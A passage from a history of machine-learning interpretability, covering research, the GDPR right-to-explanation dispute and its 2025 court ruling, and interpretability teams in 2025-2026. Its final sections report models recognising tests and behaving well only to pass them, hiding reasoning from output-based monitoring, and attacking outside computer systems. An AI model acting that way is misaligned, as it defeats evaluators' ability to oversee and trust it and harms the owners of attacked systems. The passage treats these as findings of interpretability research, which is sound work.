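- They trained a Markov model on the text and passed its state probabilities to the output layer of a small LSTM, which had only to fill the gaps in the Markov model's predictions (the "sequential hybrid").
- They trained both parts together (the "joint hybrid").

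The data were a million characters of Shakespeare, five million of the Linux operating system's source code and five million from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The score was the average log-probability that a model gave to the correct next character, so numbers closer to zero are better. On the Penn Treebank, adding a Markov model with 20 states to an LSTM with five memory numbers improved the score from −2.22 to −2.06, which means the geometric average probability rose from 10.9% to 12.7%. With 20 memory numbers, the gain was only 0.01, from −1.72 to −1.71.

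A plain LSTM with ten memory numbers scored −1.99 and had only slightly more parameters than the −2.06 hybrid (1,830 against 1,715), so enlarging the network was the better way to improve prediction. The hybrid's advantage is that its network has fewer numbers to interpret. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured the text according to each part's state and found that the two parts had learned partly different features. On Shakespeare, both recognised spaces. The Markov model also marked punctuation and some vowels, while the network marked punctuation other than commas. They judged this by eye and did not test whether other readers understood the hybrid better.

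The joint hybrid did worse than an LSTM of the same size in the June version. In a revision that September, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez reported that the joint hybrid did better than the sequential hybrid on Shakespeare, the smallest dataset, but worse on the other two, and took about ten times as long to train. By November, they had adopted Lipton's distinction between transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Krakovna later worked on AI safety at DeepMind.

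### Where people and networks look

Some networks that answer questions about images first use an attention mechanism to give each region a weight. A map of these weights looks like an explanation, and Ribeiro and colleagues had listed attention-based networks among the interpretable models. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) checked whether the maps resemble human attention.

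The researchers showed people a blurred picture with a question, such as what game someone is playing, and asked them to sharpen the parts that would help answer it by rubbing with the mouse. About 800 online workers took part, and the final dataset covers nearly 60,000 question-image pairs. To check the resulting maps, the researchers showed the partly sharpened pictures to other people, who answered 78.7% of questions correctly, against 80.0% for those who saw the original pictures. In this version of the task, the people sharpening the pictures also saw the correct answer, so the maps may partly show where people look to justify an answer they already know.

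The team divided each map into a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the squares by attention and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with human maps | All images | Images without centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Best question-answering network | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Model of where people look with no question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Other people | 0.62 | not reported |

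The networks agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. They even did worse than a model that doesn't use the question and predicts where people look when viewing a picture freely. That model mostly predicts the centre of the picture, where people often look anyway. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated positively with the centre, the best network did better than that model.

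The study shows that these networks attended to different places than people did. The maps may still describe the networks accurately, because the networks may have answered correctly from other parts of the picture. Testing whether the maps are accurate would require changing the regions with high weights and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The disagreement between the two approaches became sharper after the workshop. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and similar bodies should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin reasoned that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user may not know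 where.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. If a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data, an explanation based on race might match most of its predictions even though the model does not use race. Rudin thought that the news organisation ProPublica had made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use for bail and parole. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the variables, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

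COMPAS was also Rudin's main example of an unnecessary black box. It uses more than 130 factors. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was no more accurate than a machine-learned model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20; or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
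- anyone with more than three prior offences.

This is good evidence that COMPAS gains little from its extra factors, but weaker evidence about complex models in general. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin noted that it would probably be readable if published.

More generally, Rudin argued that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts. In a project to predict failures of New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, offers a reason to expect this. Many different models are often about equally accurate on the same data, so a designer can look for a readable one among them, while a post-hoc method has to imitate one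 particular black box. Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, replied that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose explanations may not match how they reached a diagnosis. They cited an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with the help of AI. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps, because they were better at telling when to overrule the AI. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledged studies in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on AI or make worse decisions.

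The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin's rule would still allow a black box for reading X-rays if no readable model performed as well, and Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted in 2016 that readable models can be preferable when they match a black box. The two sides still disagree largely about how often readable models do. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable model made of curves, much like Caruana's. A predictor built only from the black box's explanations reached 0.895. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations performs well, since its users keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what the readable model would show them. This answers the point about accuracy, but not the example about race, in which an explanation predicts well but gives the wrong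 reasons.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Researchers can check an explanation method by running it on a readable model, where the right answer is known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) does this with a model that predicts heart disease from survey answers. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the model's true ranking of its inputs with the rankings from LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs.

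A model-agnostic version of SHAP improved from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME levelled off at about 0.63, so it put roughly one pair of inputs in five in the wrong order. LIME's list of the ten most important inputs contained only about six of the true ten. The test is hard for LIME because the ranking covers the whole dataset, while Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to explain single predictions.

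Faithfulness also depends on the dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on many models of similar accuracy. On California house prices, both methods failed a faithfulness check 6% of the time. On wine quality ratings, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%.

### Experiments with people

Readable models don't have this problem, but people may still use them badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants. One of the researchers was Hanna Wallach, who had spoken at the workshop. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a model with two inputs and others a model with eight, and either the formula was visible or the model was a black box. The predictions shown were the same in all four groups,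 so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The two-input formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw this short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict (p < 0.001). But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

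The most surprising result was that people who could see a formula stayed closer to a bad prediction than people with a black box (p = 0.003). The researchers tested this with an invented one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms, for which the formula gives an absurd $1,516,000. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In a third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

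The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this on another 800 participants by warning half of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people shown the formula still did worse than people shown the black box, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly.

The participants were members of the public working with one kind of model. Experts may behave differently, but they can make mistakes too. The version published at CHI in 2021 cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists overtrusted and misused two interpretability tools, one for SHAP and one for additive models like Caruana's.

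The readable formula did help the researchers themselves. They saw in it that the model put far too high a value on an extra bathroom, much as Caruana's team had spotted the asthma pattern, and then designed the three-bathroom apartment.

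## What followed in law, teaching and research

The workshop's only paper on law probably had more influence outside computer science than any of the others. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would create a right to explanation, meaning that people could demand to know how an algorithm had reached a decision about them. Legal scholars soon disputed the claim, and the EU's highest court ruled on the question in 2025.

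### The dispute over the GDPR

The European Parliament adopted the GDPR in April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive. Unlike the directive, which each member state had to put into national law, the GDPR applies directly across the EU. It also covers companies elsewhere that process EU residents' data, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Goodman and Flaxman therefore thought machine-learning researchers should take it seriously.

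They built their case from several articles:

- **Article 22** gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person consents, but they must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.
- **Articles 13 and 14** require companies that make such decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request the same information.
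- **Article 12** requires companies to communicate in a concise and intelligible form.

Goodman and Flaxman argued that people can explain an algorithm's decision only if they can understand the trained model. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions. For example, it should tell a loan applicant which facts mattered most, and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. They thought the GDPR went some way towards dealing with two other obstacles, secrecy and technical jargon, but that researchers would have to address the mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning. They expected this mismatch to be worst for neural networks, and warned that the law could require a "complete overhaul of standard and widely used algorithmic techniques". The August 2016 version of their paper cites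 the WHI proceedings as a sign that researchers were starting to work on the problem.

Goodman and Flaxman also argued that preventing discrimination requires explanations. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, but deleting those data does little if a postcode reveals the same information. Deleting everything correlated with them could leave a model with no useful data. They added a simulation in which even perfectly fair data led to unfair decisions. They generated 500 loan applicants who each had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The simulated lender approved a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for repayment was above 90%. When fewer than 30% of the applicants were non-white, the lender refused every non-white applicant.

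This happens because estimates for small groups are less certain. Suppose 100 applicants are non-white, 400 are white, and exactly 95% of each group repay. The usual formula for logistic regression puts the lower end of the interval at about 88.5% for the non-white group and 92.4% for the white group, so only the white applicants get loans. Deleting suspicious inputs is not a general fix for this bias, and Goodman and Flaxman concluded that people need to understand how discrimination arises in a particular system.

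Goodman and Flaxman later became less sure about the law. In their August 2016 abstract, they wrote that the GDPR "will" effectively create a right to explanation. In a later abstract, they wrote that it "may" do so, and only for decisions that significantly affect a person.

The main objection came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a specific decision. In their view, the GDPR gave people only a limited right to general information. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Article 22 does not include an explanation among the safeguards that companies must provide. Wachter and colleagues also found that an earlier draft had included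 a right to have specific decisions explained, and they thought the legislators had dropped it on purpose.

Selbst and Powles (2018), in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 do create the right, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They wanted courts to interpret "meaningful information" by its function, as at least enough for people to exercise their other rights. On this reading, a general description of a credit-scoring system would often not be enough, because an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what caused it.

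Other scholars doubted that a right to explanation should be the goal. The subtitle of Edwards and Veale's *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) suggested that a "right to better decisions" might replace it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell still held that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, but proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give anyway. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result, for instance that an applicant with one fewer missed payment would have got the loan. A company can find such a change by rerunning the model with different inputs, so nobody needs to understand the model's internal logic.

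### The Court of Justice's ruling

The case that settled much of the dispute concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's credit standing insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in 2019.

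CK still received no useful explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had supplied a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that CK's credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision thought this information was sufficient, so CK sued again.

A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check the answer, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year. Lipton would call most of this transparency.

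The Vienna court then referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Much like Selbst and Powles, they reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They also used recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, to interpret the binding article.

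A company must now explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data clearly enough for that person to understand which data it used, even if the system is complex. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible to that person. The judges suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed.

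Companies can still invoke trade secrets to withhold information, but they must show that information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. EU law does not allow Austria to exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court still has to decide CK's dispute, but the Court's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar question.

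Goodman and Flaxman were therefore correct that the right exists, although it applies only to automated decisions covered by Article 22. The overhaul of algorithms that they thought possible now looks unnecessary, since a company can work out counterfactuals for a black box without examining its inner workings. Other post-hoc explanations may be less likely to meet the "actually applied" requirement, because they can give the wrong reasons, as in Rudin's example about race and rearrest. The judges did not specify how a court should test for this.

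Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to explanation. It applies when a person believes that a significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a human makes the final decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that systems for checking individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the right could matter to people in CK's position.

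The EU has since postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *EU AI Act high-risk deadline moved to 2 December 2027*. The new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit checks, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it still appears to apply from 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

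### Later workshops and teaching

WHI met again at ICML in Sydney in 2017 and in Stockholm in 2018. ICML called the meeting of 17 July 2020 the fifth, which implies there was a fourth, presumably in 2019.

The organisers described the series in much the same way each time, and in 2017 and 2020 they gave the same reason for meeting as in 2016. ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the announcement for the 2017 meeting in Sydney, listed several topics from the first meeting, including rule learning, visual analytics, additive models like Caruana's and the psychology of concept learning. It also listed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. By 2020 the organisers also presented interpretability as a bridge to research on machine reasoning and planning.

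Two of the three original organisers, Kim and Varshney, were still running the workshop in 2020. ICML lists five other organisers for that year, including Dennis Wei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on two-level rules, and Adrian Weller, who helped organise the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning.

Kim also helped organise *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, a one-day workshop in December 2016 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It shared many topics with WHI but put more emphasis on learning about the world from a model. In the organisers' example, a model that predicts crime might reveal what drives crime, which could help policymakers even if they never used the predictions.

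Not everyone in AI safety thought this work was relevant to long-term risks. Krakovna (2016), who had presented the hybrid text models at WHI, wrote in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* that the interpretability workshop at NIPS focused on near-term safety issues. None of the papers Krakovna picked out as relevant to long-term safety came from that workshop. Most were about how a system could infer what people want from their behaviour.

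In 2017 Kim and Doshi-Velez gave an ICML tutorial called *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They covered work from early AI systems to deep learning, presented a definition of interpretability and a scheme for evaluating it similar to those in their paper of that year, and ended with open problems for new researchers. That December NIPS held a symposium on interpretability in Long Beach. The organisers invited papers for and against interpretability, planned a moderated debate, and launched a competition on explaining models.

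### Why the field grew

Research on interpretability was growing quickly within a year or so of the workshop. In their tutorial abstract, Kim and Doshi-Velez described a "surge of interest" and linked it to the spread of machine-learning systems. The NIPS organisers connected the subject with the success of deep neural networks, whose learned features are hard to interpret. They were all active in the field, and one of them was a founder of WHI, but none credited the workshop in these explanations.

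Public money and legislation also encouraged research on interpretability. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015 and began a four-year research effort in 2017. The EU was negotiating the GDPR before the workshop met, so companies would have had to deal with its rules on automated decisions even without the workshop. But Goodman and Flaxman helped bring those rules to researchers' attention. The legal paper *Do Algorithms Rule the World?* (2018) cites their work as a contribution to WHI, which shows that some lawyers knew of it through the workshop.

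The field is now far too large to meet in one room. The 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed came from just two years of three conferences. That count is not directly comparable with WHI's 24 short papers, because the survey drew on main conferences held after machine learning as a whole had grown enormously. Some of the increase would have happened even if interpretability had kept the same share of researchers' attention.

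Much of the recent growth has been in mechanistic interpretability. In the introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Wiblin wrote that the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering neural networks.

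This research has closer links to "Visualization for Deep Learning", the workshop that overlapped with WHI, than to WHI itself. One of that workshop's speakers, Christopher Olah, is on the Shallow Review list of researchers. Another, Martin Wattenberg, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and non-profit research groups. The visualisation workshop's question of which part of a network is responsible for an output is still central to mechanistic research. WHI had also invited work on interpreting black boxes, but many of its papers dealt with readable models or with explanations from outside the network.

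### The laboratories' teams in 2025 and 2026

The best-known teams have recently stopped treating a complete understanding of networks as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from full reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on AI safety. They said that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, but did not rule it out.

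Their main example of what went wrong was the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features in the hope that people can understand each one. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured success mostly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. The researchers could not tell from better scores whether the method was useful, and results on practical tasks were often disappointing. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

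Doshi-Velez and Kim warned in 2017 against relying on computed measures of this kind. Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a practical task at the start and checking progress against it.

They took their example of useful work from Anthropic. Before the company released the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They could show that the first result was misleading without a full account of the network.

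One commenter on the post objected that researchers who always ask about impact will miss the most important discoveries, because nobody could have predicted the practical effects of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The disagreement is partly about time. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, a theory that takes decades will come too late, but small improvements may not be enough either.

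Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people have mostly monitored language models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The team also investigates real incidents, such as Claude models attacking outside computer systems, which raise the question of what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

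Commercial interest in interpretability has also grown. In late 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or a partnership.

Lipton's worry that a plausible explanation can mislead also applies to one of Anthropic's newer methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to put another model's internal activity into words and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description alone, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

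The reconstruction step partly guards against misleading descriptions, because a description with no information about the activity would be useless for rebuilding it. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, and the two models could in principle use words in ways a human reader would misinterpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.
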